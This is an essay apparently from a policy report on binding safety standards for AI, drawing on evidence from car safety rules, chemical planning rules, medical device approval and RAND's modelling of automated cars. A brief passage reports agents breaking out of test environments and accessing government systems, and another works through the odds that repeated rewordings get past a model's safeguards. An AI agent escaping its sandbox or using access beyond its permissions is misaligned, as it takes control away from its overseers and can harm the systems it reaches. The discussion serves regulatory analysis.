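No single score could certify that a general-purpose model is safe. Such a model has many uses, unlike a brake, which has one job and can be judged by its stopping distance. It has no standard unit of use, such as a mile driven or a scan read, against which to count failures, and an answer that helps one user may harm another. A rule can still cover particular kinds of behaviour.

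The EU already has one such standard. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes, if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The standard sets no numerical limit, so regulators have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

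This kind of rule works best when an examiner can recognise the harm from the output alone. An explanation of how a poison acts is harder to judge this way, because a medical student and a murderer might receive the same text. Banning such explanations would block useful answers, and making the rule depend on the user's intentions would require the model to guess them.

Testing these safeguards is also harder than testing whether a car detects pedestrians, because people deliberately try to defeat them. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 random requests without a failure show that the model produces forbidden output less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But someone who tries 1,000 different wordings against a safeguard that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through, if each attempt is independent. A more useful standard would specify how much effort the safeguard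 must withstand, for example ten skilled attackers working for a week, and would need regular updates as attackers learn.

Rules can also limit what an AI agent does, whatever task it is performing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A standard could require an agent to use only the accounts and files that its user has given it access to, and to stop when told. A log of its actions would show whether it complied, although somebody would have to define the permissions precisely.

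Accuracy is best regulated in the finished product. If a company uses a general-purpose model to build software that reads medical scans, regulators can hold that software to the same error limits as any other scan reader, without assessing what else the model can do. But the company depends on a supplier that may change the model every few weeks. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to the companies that build on them, though a description of a new version will not show whether it finds as many cancers as the old one. The company needs to be able to keep using the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one.

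## Do binding standards make people safer, and at what cost?

Most binding rules for AI are too recent to have changed accident rates. The best evidence on what such rules achieve comes from older products, and the longest record is for American cars, which have had to meet federal safety standards since 1968.

### Fifty years of car safety rules

NHTSA's press release *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths by 2019. The research behind it, *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), attributes only 552,174 of them, or 64 per cent, to the standards and the rest to equipment that car makers fitted voluntarily.

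The agency has to calculate how many deaths were prevented because it can't observe them. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, explains the method with 1,000 drivers who died in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy would have cut the deaths by 12.1 per cent, to 879. Lap-and-shoulder belts, if all the drivers had worn them, would have cut the remainder by 42 per cent, to 510, and air bags would have cut that by another 25.3 per cent, to 381. The percentages come from comparing the crashes of vehicles built just before and just after each model got the equipment. For a given year, the agency starts with the number of people who died and uses these percentages to calculate how many more would have died in cars without the equipment.

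Deaths per mile among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that better vehicles reduced the risk by 56 per cent and that everything else, such as safer roads, less drunk driving and faster ambulances, reduced it by 57 per cent. Together, these reductions leave 0.44 × 0.43, or about 19 per cent, of the original risk. But the estimate for vehicles includes the effect of more people wearing seat belts. Fewer than 15 per cent wore them in 1983 and more than 80 per cent did by 2007, largely because states passed laws requiring it. Cars had been fitted with belts for years by then, so many of the lives saved depended on binding rules for drivers as well as for vehicles.

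It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the car standards themselves. Simons and colleagues start from the share of new vehicles that already had the equipment when NHTSA proposed a rule. If 30 per cent had it then and all new vehicles have it two years later, they count 30 percentage points as voluntary and 70 as the effect of the rule. They keep that split for every later year, which assumes that the share would never have risen without the rule. If voluntary fitting would have grown by 10 points a year, every new vehicle would have had the equipment after seven years anyway, and the rule only made this happen sooner.

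Voluntary fitting can grow even faster than that. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in 16.8 per cent of new light trucks in 2004 and 49.4 per cent in 2007, though the rule did not cover all new light trucks until 2012. Some makers may have fitted it early because they expected the rule, and the method errs in the other direction when it counts them as volunteers. On balance, 64 per cent is probably too high.

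The comparison of costs and benefits is more robust. Simons and colleagues estimate that the equipment they attribute to the standards cost $586 billion over 52 years, including the fuel needed to carry its weight. That is about $1.1 million per life saved, without counting the injuries it prevented, compared with the $11.3 million at which they value preventing a death. If makers would have fitted half of this equipment anyway, the standards saved only half as many lives but also imposed only half the cost, so the cost per life hardly changes.

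Rules for driving software may not work as well. Belts and air bags each do one job, and Kahane found that their effectiveness stayed stable over the years. A driving program may change every few weeks, so a careful before-and-after study could measure software that cars no longer run. But a car standard takes decades to reach every vehicle because old cars stay on the road, while Waymo corrected its whole fleet within weeks of the collisions with the pickup truck. A software rule could therefore save lives much sooner than the belt rules did, or do harm sooner if it is a bad rule.

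Car makers also respond to incentives other than law. In 1995 IIHS, the insurers' institute, began its own crash tests, which no company has to pass, to encourage designs that go beyond the federal standards. But such ratings work by influencing buyers, so like Finkel's trustmark they give companies little reason to protect bystanders.

### Planning rules and toxic chemicals

Many AI rules are management standards, and the best test of whether these work comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states required plants that used toxic chemicals to review their processes and plan how to reduce the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes in those states with changes elsewhere, using records from just over 31,000 plants.

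Plants under the planning rules reduced their toxic releases by 30 per cent more than other plants did, according to the project's final report, Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*. States that adopt such rules may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. Bennear allowed for several of these differences, including other regulations and residents' attitudes to the environment. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which also used differences in when states acted, found that prevention programmes can affect releases.

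Plants reported their own releases and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a set amount, so reported releases could fall by more than actual releases. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of one and nothing of the other, because its use of the other has dropped just below the threshold. Its reported releases have halved, but it may really have released 995 pounds. They estimate that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could be due to chemicals dropping below the threshold. Plants in other states faced thresholds too, so this does not cancel Bennear's result, but it would inflate the result if the planning rules gave plants an extra reason to get below the threshold.

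If robot-taxi companies report fewer crashes, the drop could be just as ambiguous. The cars might be safer, or fewer of their crashes might meet the definition.

The factories also had an incentive that AI companies may lack. Careful planning may show a plant that it is wasting chemicals, and wasting less saves it money. Stavins and Miller expect plants to act on their plans where reductions are cheap and to do little where they are expensive. This is efficient, but it means that planning mostly leads to improvements a company is willing to make once it notices them. In the earlier example of two robot-taxi companies, light testing was more profitable whatever the rival did, and writing a plan would not have changed that. Bennear's result therefore supports the management standards that Coglianese and Crum want for AI, but chiefly against risks that companies have overlooked. When a company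 knows about a risk and profits from taking it, someone outside the company has to be able to reject its plan.

### What approval costs, and what it buys

Approval before sale delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2014) examined American approvals of medical devices from 1977 to 2007 and found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in review than the next company's version. The published version (2017) estimates the cost of the extra wait at 7 per cent or more of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

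Stern found that how novel a device's technology was had little to do with how long the FDA took to review it. But once the FDA had published guidance on what an application should contain and how it would be judged, review times for later devices fell by about 40 per cent. Part of that fall may reflect experience, since the FDA tends to write guidance after it has seen several products of a kind. Even so, the finding counts against the common assumption that more rules always mean more delay.

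The finding applies fairly well to AI where a regulator must approve a product and has not published a threshold for approval. Under Regulation 185, for example, the first company to seek approval for a driverless taxi will pay to find out how much evidence is enough, and its rivals will learn from the answer. The finding applies less to most AI medical devices, which reach the market by being shown to resemble an existing product.

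Looser rules can also speed up innovation. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied established types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class, and compared them with similar types it had not moved.

| Change | Innovation and competition | Serious harm to patients |
|---|---|---|
| From class III to class II (soft contact lenses, for example) | Patents and FDA submissions up by 140 to 315 per cent; new entrants up by 600 per cent | A small rise that could be due to chance |
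| From class II to class I (ventilator tubing, for example) | A modest rise in patents; new entrants up by 72 per cent | A significant fall |

Prices of outpatient procedures that used the second group of devices fell by 32 per cent. Rogers attributes the surprising fall in harm to the law on damages. FDA clearance had given companies a defence in court. When their products moved to class I, they lost that defence and had more reason to be careful. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which fits this explanation because a small company can escape a big claim by going bankrupt.

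These results suggest that stricter review does not always protect patients. However, they apply to mature products, whose faults doctors and engineers already understood. Rogers finds that relaxing the rules early, while people are still discovering how a device fails, can increase the risk. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared Europe with the United States, where companies had to test new devices more before sale. In their model, the American requirements were close to the level that maximises the total benefit to buyers and sellers, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

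Learned software is hard to place on this scale. Programs that mark suspicious areas on breast scans have been on sale since 1998, but a newly trained network may fail in ways that the older programs did not. A regulator would do better to judge maturity by how well it can predict a product's failures than by how long that type of product has existed.

Europe has since tightened its device rules, and there is less evidence on the effect. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review, reports that until 2026 the claim that delay under these rules reduces innovation rested largely on companies' own accounts. A newer economic model shows why delay should matter, because a patent's term runs while the maker waits for assessment, but it does not measure how many products Europe has lost.

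### The cost of waiting for better cars

Patients who go without a useful device are hard to count. In a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many deaths would result from delaying automated cars. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average American driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

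RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* covers 500 modelled scenarios that differ in when automated vehicles arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve. Releasing the vehicles early saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect in nearly all conditions over the short term and in all of them over the long term, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

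A much simpler calculation, using invented numbers, shows where such a large number comes from. It assumes that human drivers would cause 400,000 deaths a decade. The table gives the automated cars' share of driving, how much safer they are than people, and the lives they save.

| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early release | 10% of driving, 20% safer: 8,000 | 40%, 60% safer: 96,000 | 80%, 90% safer: 288,000 | 392,000 |
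| Waiting | None | 10%, 90% safer: 36,000 | 40%, 90% safer: 144,000 | 180,000 |
| Early release, then a backlash | 10%, 20% safer: 8,000 | None | 10%, 90% safer: 36,000 | 44,000 |

Early release saves 212,000 more lives than waiting, but hardly any in the first decade, when the cars are only a little better than human drivers. The later gain comes from earlier adoption and from improvements made through use. RAND likewise assumes that cars improve faster once they are on the road.

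Early release can save more lives than waiting even if, as sceptics warn, the improvement never comes. If the technology got stuck at 20 per cent safer, early release would save 104,000 lives in the example, while a regulator holding out for 90 per cent would never admit the cars and would save nobody. The sceptics' objection is stronger if early release itself stops the improvement, by giving companies that can already sell their cars less reason to make them safer. Waiting would then save 180,000 lives, compared with 104,000 for early release. A standard that rises over time is meant to keep companies improving their cars.

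Losing public trust is the more serious worry. A few terrible crashes early on could lead to a ban or make people refuse to ride. The third row of the table shows how much harm that could do. With these numbers, early release is still the better choice unless the chance of a backlash is above about 61 per cent. That threshold would be lower if the backlash lasted longer, and higher if waiting also carried some risk of a backlash.

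So far, the public response has mostly affected the company responsible. Uber stopped testing for nine months after the death in Tempe, and Cruise lost its driverless permits in California, but Waymo went on to drive more than 4 million miles a week. Two cases are weak evidence, and neither involved a flaw that killed people in many cities at once, so Finkel's fear that careless developers could get everyone banned is still reasonable.

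Even if RAND is right that cars should be admitted when they are 10 per cent safer, somebody has to establish that they are, and Kalra's earlier work with Paddock showed that test driving cannot establish this before release. If the regulator is wrong and the cars are 10 per cent more dangerous, they cause 4,000 extra deaths in a decade if they do a tenth of all driving, but 40 if they do a thousandth. This is a good argument for releasing a few cars in limited conditions and expanding as the evidence builds up, which gets most of the learning for a small part of the risk.

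Waymo's cars have had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than their human benchmark, so they would now pass even a rule that demanded a 75 per cent reduction. But Waymo built up that record on public roads, which it could not have done under a rule that kept driverless cars off them until they had been proved safe. Regulators still face RAND's choice with new companies that have no record.

Standards can also save lives by speeding up the adoption of safety technology. Consumer Reports' *Lives expected to be saved by equipping existing auto safety technologies* estimates that fitting existing safety technology to every American car and light truck would save 16,800 to 20,500 lives a year. By comparison, replacing every driver with a system 10 per cent safer would save about 3,600 of the 36,000 people who die in road crashes each year. Both figures assume that the whole fleet has changed, which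 would take many years. Still, anyone who opposes rules for automated cars because delay kills people has the same reason to support rules that require proven safety equipment.

### Rules that come too early

Companies told Vallance's review that regulating too early is riskier than regulating too late. Design standards do carry this risk. In 2018, a rule that required separate programs for detecting objects and planning a route would have seemed sensible, since an inspector could check each one. It would now forbid the end-to-end systems that several companies are developing, and might have stopped anyone from finding out whether those systems are safer.

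A behavioural standard avoids that mistake because any system that stops for the pedestrian passes. But it can still lock in the wrong measure, as the early air-bag tests did by using only dummies the size of an average man. Companies then spend money to pass the test when they could have spent it on a danger the test leaves out.

But waiting also hurts innovators. Stern's results suggest that companies lose months when nobody has told them what a regulator will accept. A regulator can publish guidance early, make binding the parts that prove useful, and set a date for reviewing each figure. This works only if officials have time for the reviews.

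### Costs that fall hardest on small companies

Approval is expensive. Rogers cites a survey of 204 companies, most of them young, in which the average reported cost of getting a device through the 510(k) route was $24 million, and through premarket approval $75 million. The companies had a reason to give high figures, but the burden seems to affect who enters a market. Stern found that the share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 per cent lower among the first to enter the market for a new kind of device than among later entrants. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, which concerns medical software in Europe, also identifies a lack of regulatory knowledge as an obstacle, especially for start-ups.

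This evidence gives some support to Sacks's complaint that compliance costs protect large AI developers. It does not establish his charge of regulatory capture, because a rule can burden small companies more even if nobody designed it to.

Exempting small companies is the obvious remedy, but a poor one when their products can injure bystanders, because a start-up's robot taxi can hurt a pedestrian as badly as a large company's. Rogers also found that the threat of lawsuits did least to improve safety among small companies, so an exemption would remove the rule from the companies that liability restrains least.

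Lowering the cost of showing that a product is safe is more promising. Regulators can publish example safety cases, give start-ups time on a public test track and charge them lower fees, as the FDA does for small device makers. Clear pass marks would also help newcomers, who have to rely on the written rule because, unlike large companies, they can't afford lawyers and engineers who know from experience what officials want.

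### Who will do the checking?

Binding standards work only if regulators have officials who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. The National Engineering Policy Centre found in 2023 that regulators were short of people who understood machine learning. Staffing has since worsened in at least one important agency, NHTSA, which lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, many through a federal offer that paid employees to resign. The total does not show how many were software specialists, but NHTSA already had limited resources for reading companies' crash reports and now has fewer people to read them.

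Opponents of regulation can fairly argue that a rule nobody can enforce burdens honest companies and gives the public false confidence. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff when it approved the 737 MAX shows this danger. Management standards make enforcement easier because officials do not need to design the tests themselves, but someone still has to judge the companies' plans.

Recruiting specialists is harder than funding them. A hundred specialists paid $300,000 each (an invented figure, well above normal government pay) would cost $30 million a year. Safety features linked to the federal standards cost Americans $38 billion in 2019, so the extra staff would add less than a thousandth to that. But AI companies can pay far more, and government pay scales rarely go that high.

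Regulators can manage with fewer experts by accepting each other's approvals, as countries do under the UN rules. An agency can also hire outside testers, provided that the agency chooses them and the company's only role is to pay. The simplest behavioural tests, such as whether a car stops for a dummy at night, require a test track and technicians more than experts in neural networks. This is a practical reason to include some pass marks even in a system that relies mainly on safety cases.

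### Finding out whether an AI rule works

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, so neither can have prevented an accident yet. Once such rules apply, their effect will be difficult to measure. Bennear could compare plants under the planning rules with plants elsewhere because a factory stays in one state, but a developer of general-purpose AI usually releases the same model everywhere. If California's law makes the developer more careful, users in Texas also benefit, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

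Robot taxis are easier to study because companies launch them city by city, under state permits that differ. A researcher could compare crash rates before and after a state tightened its rules with rates in states that changed nothing. But companies other than Waymo would first have to publish their mileage. Some makers of scan-reading software have an FDA change plan and others don't, so the agency could compare how often each group updates its products and has to recall them. The comparison would be rough, because careful companies may be more likely to ask for a plan.

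When governments write a rule, they can make better studies of its effects possible by collecting accident data for a year before the rule takes effect and by introducing it first in some regions or for some types of vehicle. NHTSA started to evaluate its car standards in 1975, seven years after the first ones took effect, and had to use a model to reconstruct the earlier years.
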